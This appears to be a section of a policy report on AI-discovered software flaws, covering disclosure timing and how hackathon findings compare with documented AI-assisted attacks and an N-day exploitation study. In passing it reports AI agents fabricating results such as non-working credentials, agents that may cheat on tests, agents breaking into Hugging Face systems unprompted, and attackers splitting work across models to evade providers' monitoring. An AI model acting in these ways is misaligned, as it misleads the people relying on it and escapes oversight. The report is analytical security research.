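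Companies that find many flaws also have trouble disclosing them. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the security vendor Chainguard wrote that its project had collected more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches. It said the bottleneck was responsible disclosure, not writing the fixes. Its first batch was about 50 low-risk flaws, roughly 0.1% of the findings. The newest versions of the software no longer had these flaws, but many people still ran older ones. Chainguard sells secure software, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but its account fits what the maintainers describe.

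OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) advises people who report flaws to supply a patch and code that demonstrates the flaw. A patch helps only if someone competent has reviewed it, since AI-written patches can pass every automated check and still be wrong, as many did in AIxCC. Before an event that targets other people's software, an organiser should ask the maintainers how many reports they can handle and budget for engineers to check all reports and patches before they are sent. If a project can handle only ten reports a month, sending it 200 will probably delay fixes for the worst flaws.

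### What to publish, and when

Both attackers and people who want to check an event's results would like to see every flaw, the evidence for it and the agents' logs.

ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws it finds with AI, argued in the mailing-list discussion that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while publication puts them under pressure and helps attackers. The case for private reports is even stronger when users are slow to install patches, as Chainguard found, because a flaw may stay useful to attackers for years after the maintainers have fixed it.

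Another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* replied that someone else may be finding the same flaw with the same tool. If that person is an attacker, keeping the flaw secret leaves only the defenders uninformed. Users who know about a flaw can sometimes protect themselves before it is fixed, for example by turning off the affected feature.

Whether to publish a flaw immediately or hold it under embargo depends largely on how quickly other people would find it. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding it each week, the chance over a traditional 90-day embargo, or about 13 weeks, is about 12%. If the weekly chance is 10%, the total rises to about 75%, which makes a long embargo much riskier. But publishing before there is a repair gives the flaw to every attacker at once, so even a 75% risk mainly favors faster repairs and shorter embargoes. Immediate publication makes sense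 when attackers are already using the flaw and users can protect themselves.

Readers can usually check a measurement without the details of unrepaired flaws. An organiser can publish the number of confirmed findings, the false alarms, the models and budgets, the staff hours and the rules for counting without helping an attacker much. Logs are harder to publish because they may contain working attacks, but they are also the best evidence of whether an agent cheated. One solution is to let independent reviewers read them in private and publish their own conclusions, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

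Delaying publication also helps. Zhang and colleagues had access to AIxCC's complete results and plan to release their data, some of it subject to DARPA's timetable. An organiser can publish planted flaws much sooner than real ones, because nobody runs the altered software. However, flaws are less useful for testing later models once they have been published.

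## Comparing the results with attacks seen in the world

A hackathon organiser can publish every attempt, including the failures, but nobody has a record like that for real attacks. The public learns about those from victims who notice something wrong, security companies that investigate, and AI companies that search their own logs. A commissioner checking hackathon results against real attacks is therefore comparing a fairly complete record with a patchy one.

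### What a fair comparison needs

Hackathon findings and real attacks should be compared only when they involve the same kind of flaw and reach the same level of evidence. A criminal logging in with a stolen password isn't evidence of how well models find errors in code. On the scale from a candidate flaw to a compromised network, a real intrusion is at the top and most hackathon findings are near the bottom, so 400 findings don't outweigh four intrusions.

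The attacker's skill and aims matter too. Hackathon teams try to find as many flaws as they can, while an attacker usually needs only one way in and will take the easiest. Aims also affect which attacks become public. Extortionists have to tell their victims and activists want attention, but spies want to stay hidden, so the public record probably undercounts their attacks.

Someone also has to notice the attack, recognise that the attacker used AI, and publish the case. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 intrusions with AI in a year. If victims notice half of them, investigators recognise the AI in a tenth of those, and half of the recognised cases become public, the public record will contain 25. It would contain the same number if there had been only 50 intrusions, investigators had recognised the AI in every one, and half had become public, so we can't tell from the number of public cases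 which of the two happened.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code for hacking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and Claude Code did most of the work in between, largely with ordinary open-source security tools.

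Anthropic had direct evidence that the attackers used AI, because the requests went through its own service. Its estimate that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work is an inference from the pace and pattern of the requests, which arrived several times a second at their peak. This is good evidence that an agent was working by itself, but the percentage depends on how the work is measured. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the person did only a few per cent of the work, but the exploitation would not have gone ahead without their approval.

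The agent also overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. The attackers had to check everything, much as GC3's departments did. If "a handful" means about five, the attackers got into roughly one target in six. Some of the other attempts may have failed only because Anthropic was banning the accounts as it found them.

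The attackers' identity is less certain than their use of AI. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods, describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

### The criminals' zero-day of May 2026

The first known case of attackers holding a zero-day exploit apparently developed with AI came six months later. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals were planning to attack many organisations at once through a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. An attacker who had a valid password could use the flaw to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check that follows the password. Google told the vendor, which has since issued a patch.

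Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw. It based this judgment on the script's tidy textbook style, long explanations of the kind that language models write, and invented severity score. Google had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model. It doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini, and it named no other.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since someone could have found it by hand and then asked a model to write the script. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which models are better at spotting than older tools are, though people find such mistakes too.

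It is unclear how close the criminals came to using the exploit. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" its use, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered. On the scale of evidence, the case counts as an exploit, not a compromised network.

The flaw didn't come from a memory error, so it is a real-world example of the kind of flaw that a contest scored by crashes, such as AIxCC, can miss.

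The case also shows why counting news stories is a poor way to measure misuse. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries, and it has two entries for this case. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026) refers only to hackers. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026) attributes the attempt to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google attributed the zero-day to criminals, though it discussed Chinese and North Korean groups elsewhere in the same publication. A count of the entries would therefore include the case twice, once with the wrong attribution.

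### What the companies reported during 2026

A few months before the zero-day case, AI companies were describing much more limited uses of AI by attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive abilities (IT Brew, 2025). The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software more productively. By 16 November, a new edition (2026) described attackers moving beyond simple prompts to systems in which several agents work autonomously.

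The most detailed cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its hacking cases give an idea of the range:

| Who | Main ways in | Extent of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | Deception and stolen credentials | Targeted more than 20 organisations |
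| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Mostly stolen credentials | In one breach, took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Weak or stolen credentials, exposed systems and automated exploitation | Targeted about 50 organisations |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | A previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and other weaknesses in websites | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

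The Chinese-speaking group's work was the most like a hackathon. Its agents searched for flaws around the clock and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. In one month, the agents also produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices, which are candidates like GC3's 407 findings. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit such devices at several government organisations, but did not report that any of the new flaws had worked on a real target. The activist's WordPress flaw, by contrast, worked on at least four websites.

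Anthropic knew these attackers were using AI because it could see what they asked Claude to do, but it was less able to tell who they were. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so his requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary misuse. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67% had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and few used it for the kind of work that a cyber range tests.

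Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk, and the share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. The sample also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could favour the more active ones. The score measures how worrying an account's behaviour was, so the increase doesn't mean that more attacks succeeded.

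OpenAI's recent publications contain much less about hacking. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes two more influence campaigns. People may still have been using OpenAI's models to break into systems, because a company can publish its hacking cases elsewhere or not at all.

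Microsoft's evidence is different because it sees attacks on its customers' systems as well as misuse of AI. In April, its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reported that a person was typically still directing the attack. Microsoft's November summary of its annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) adds that in early July the security company Sysdig documented the first automated ransomware attack, in which an agent carried out the extortion. But the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks was still low.

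Microsoft's finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described. But Anthropic picked striking cases from among people it had already caught misusing Claude, while Microsoft was describing attacks in general. Both found that people still made the main decisions. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so an attack can do a lot of harm without being autonomous.

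### Agents that nobody told to attack

In all of these cases, people set out to misuse a model. Agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

Such incidents are good evidence of capability, since the systems are real and their owners are trying to protect them. They don't show how many criminals use AI, so a count of misuse should leave them out. They also need different remedies. Better test environments can help contain a company's own agent, while criminal misuse calls for measures such as banning attackers' accounts and preventing the theft of API keys.

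The Hugging Face case also shows how hard it is for a victim to recognise an AI attacker, since OpenAI's investigators had to trace the intrusion to its source. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on their own computer, no company would have had logs to check.

### New flaws at events, old weaknesses in attacks

Most events reward teams for finding new flaws, but most attackers in the public record got in without using one. Anthropic found that the attacks in its September cases relied on familiar methods, such as stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing (tricking people into giving up access). In the AI-orchestrated intrusions that Microsoft saw, the attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services running software with known flaws.

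A new flaw takes an attacker time to find and may stop working as soon as someone notices it, and a stolen password often works just as well. The comparison therefore gives a commissioner little reason to treat the number of new flaws found at a hackathon as a forecast of attacks.

AI did help the attackers in ways that a contest to find flaws doesn't measure. Anthropic describes individuals handling dozens of victims at once, and breaches that took two or three hours. The models sorted stolen data, wrote tools and worked out how unfamiliar networks were organised, work that used to take a team. A cyber range tests some of this because it scores what happens after the initial break-in. Almost no event tests deception, since organisers have good reason to forbid teams from tricking real staff.

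If a commissioner wants results relevant to ordinary attacks, the test should run on a copy of the organisation's own network and include known flaws and a few stolen passwords. It should also record how much human time each successful intrusion took. That number would be easier to compare with Anthropic's cases than a list of new flaws would be.

### How quickly a model can exploit a flaw after the patch

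N-days are the best basis for comparing tests with real attacks, because attackers use them constantly and an evaluator can measure them. When a vendor publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to find where the flaw was. Working backwards from a patch used to take scarce experts weeks, which gave users time to install it.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of that time remains. They gave models 18 recent security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows. Firefox's source code is public but Windows' isn't, so for Windows the models had to work from the compiled program. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic had turned off its safeguards. Each model made three attempts at each flaw.

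The researchers scored two stages: triggering the flaw to cause a crash, and then turning it into a working exploit. In the Firefox tests, a working exploit had to run code of the model's choice. In the Windows tests, it had to gain full control of the machine. For Firefox, an automatic grader checked that each result worked on the old version and failed on the patched one, so that a model got no credit for triggering a different flaw. For Windows, the graders repeated each attack on a fresh machine and checked for cheating.

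| Model | Firefox crashes, out of 18 | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes, out of 21 | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each produced one Firefox exploit, and only Mythos Preview produced any for Windows. As in ExploitBench, the models differed much less on crashes than on exploits. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the researchers gave three of the models 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while the other two did so on only one.

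Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The times are for the fastest of three attempts, and the 12-hour figure applies if the attacker works on all the flaws at once. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

Defenders are slower than that. The median fix for the Firefox flaws reached users 19 days after it appeared in the public code. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Suppose an organisation takes 11 days to install a patch. If attackers need a month to write an exploit, the organisation is never exposed. If they need a week, it is exposed for four days, and if they need half a day, for more than ten.

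Microsoft's predictions were also little help in judging what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of them. The model turned one rated "unlikely" into a full exploit. The ratings were designed with human attackers in mind, so organisations that use them to decide which patches can wait may need to reconsider.

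None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still have to get through the browser's outer defences. The Windows flaws help only someone who already has a limited account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also chose flaws that a computer could grade, which may be easier for models than other flaws.

They conclude that a lone operator without specialist skills could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The study supports the claim about speed, at least for an operator with Mythos Preview and no safeguards. It doesn't test the claim about skill, because Anthropic's researchers built the test set-up and no beginners took part.

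### How quickly attackers exploit known flaws

Attackers also appear to be exploiting vulnerabilities faster, though the statistics don't show that AI is the cause. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have exploited. According to Microsoft, CISA added more than 110 between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. Microsoft also puts the median time from discovery "in the wild" to a usable attack at under 24 hours. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

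These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the time to exploitation has shrunk from a month to a week or a day. Some of the flaws in CISA's catalogue were probably zero-days that attackers were already using when the maintainers announced them. Such a flaw goes into the catalogue within days of its disclosure, even if the exploit took a year to write. Microsoft's 24 hours starts from a flaw's discovery, not its disclosure. None of the figures distinguishes attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

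Testing whether patches now lead to attacks faster would require comparing the time from patch to attack in each year, using only flaws that nobody was exploiting before disclosure. Accounting for attackers' use of AI would be harder.

CISA's catalogue also shows how few flaws attackers are known to use. Microsoft expects about 72,000 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2026. At the pace of those seven months, CISA would add about 190 exploited flaws a year, or one for every 380 new public entries. Attackers certainly exploit more flaws than CISA knows about, but even ten times as many would be under 3% of the new entries. So a hackathon that finds 100 real flaws has probably prevented far fewer than 100 attacks.

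### Misuse may lag behind capability

In tests, models can take over a hardened network or write an exploit from a patch overnight. The public record contains relatively few such attacks. One explanation is that attackers haven't caught up yet.

Part of the gap between tests and attacks may exist only because evaluators have better models than criminals do. In the hacking cases that Anthropic published in September, the attackers all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable. In the N-day study, Opus 4.8 produced two exploits and Mythos Preview produced 16.

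A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Restricting access can evidently delay misuse, though one group's failure isn't enough to tell for how long.

Attackers may also have little reason to start looking for new flaws. If stolen passwords still work, a criminal gains more from an agent that tries thousands of them than from one that finds new flaws. In that case, better models would mostly produce more of the same attacks, and attackers could continue to lag in finding new flaws even after they had access to the strongest models.

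If access is the main obstacle, the delay shouldn't last long. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's small company network in April 2026, so on that estimate an open-weight model could do something similar from about November. No company could ban an attacker's account or turn that model off. An increase in attacks on weakly defended networks over the following months would fit this explanation.

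### Misuse may go unnoticed

The other explanation is that attackers are already doing much more with AI than anyone has recognised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid its monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that one attacker may use several models at different stages. Each company then sees only part of the attack, and that part may look harmless.

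Victims see even less. Microsoft collects more than 165 trillion security signals a day, according to the *Digital Defense Report*, but a record of a login or a command doesn't show whether a person or an agent was behind it. Speed can be a clue, although attackers automated their work long before language models existed. Google recognised the criminals' zero-day as AI-written only because the code still showed the model's style.

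John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called that case "the tip of the iceberg", according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. He argued that if criminals are doing this, states with far greater resources probably are too. SecurityWeek reports that Google saw a Chinese group experimenting with AI to automate the exploitation of flaws, which gives his argument some support. Hultquist is probably right that there are other cases, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many.

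Both explanations are probably partly true. The lag is better supported for the strongest closed models, because their developers have the logs and have searched them. Missed cases are more likely with open-weight models and stolen accounts, where investigators have few logs or misleading ones.

### Why GC3's clean record doesn't settle it

The British government had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws its hackathons found, as either explanation would predict. Attackers may lag behind and not have found the flaws yet, or some may have found them and left no trace that the departments recognised.

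Finding that attackers had exploited none of the 407 flaws would be unsurprising even if both explanations were wrong. The catalogue figures suggest that attackers exploit one flaw in 380. At that rate, the expected number of exploited flaws among the 407 is about one, and the chance of there being none is about a third. The rate is only a rough guide, because the catalogue covers products that many organisations use and GC3's flaws were in the government's own code. Some of the 407 may not have been real either, which would make finding no exploitation more likely.

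The teams searched in the spring of 2026, just as the strongest models were appearing, and departments then fixed the worst flaws, so attackers had little time to use those models on the unfixed code. If a department had discovered an intrusion, it might have learned from its records which flaw the attacker used, but not whether AI had helped to find it.

### Evidence that could separate the two

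Investigators could re-examine intrusions from 2025 for signs of AI use that they didn't know to look for then. They should find many more early cases if misuse has mostly gone unnoticed, but few if misuse lags behind what the models can do. They would need to date each case by when the attack happened, because a rise in discoveries in 2027 could come from either more attacks or better detection.

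Attackers' own computers would be the best source, since they may hold the conversations with the model. Suppose police seize the machines of 40 groups and find that 20 had used AI, but investigators had recognised it in only five of those. The true number of AI-assisted groups would then be about four times the recognised number, at least among groups that get caught. Anthropic used its logs to find one group whose methods Microsoft had also described in July, in an account of attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. If AI companies and incident responders shared their lists in confidence, they could use the overlap to estimate how many cases both had missed, with the same arithmetic as for two hackathon teams.

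The total number of attacks is another test, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising that AI was used. If attackers were secretly using models to find and exploit many new flaws, CISA should be adding zero-days to its catalogue faster than in earlier years. A steady rate would count against widespread hidden misuse of this kind, but it would not rule out a few careful spies who use a new flaw once and are never caught.
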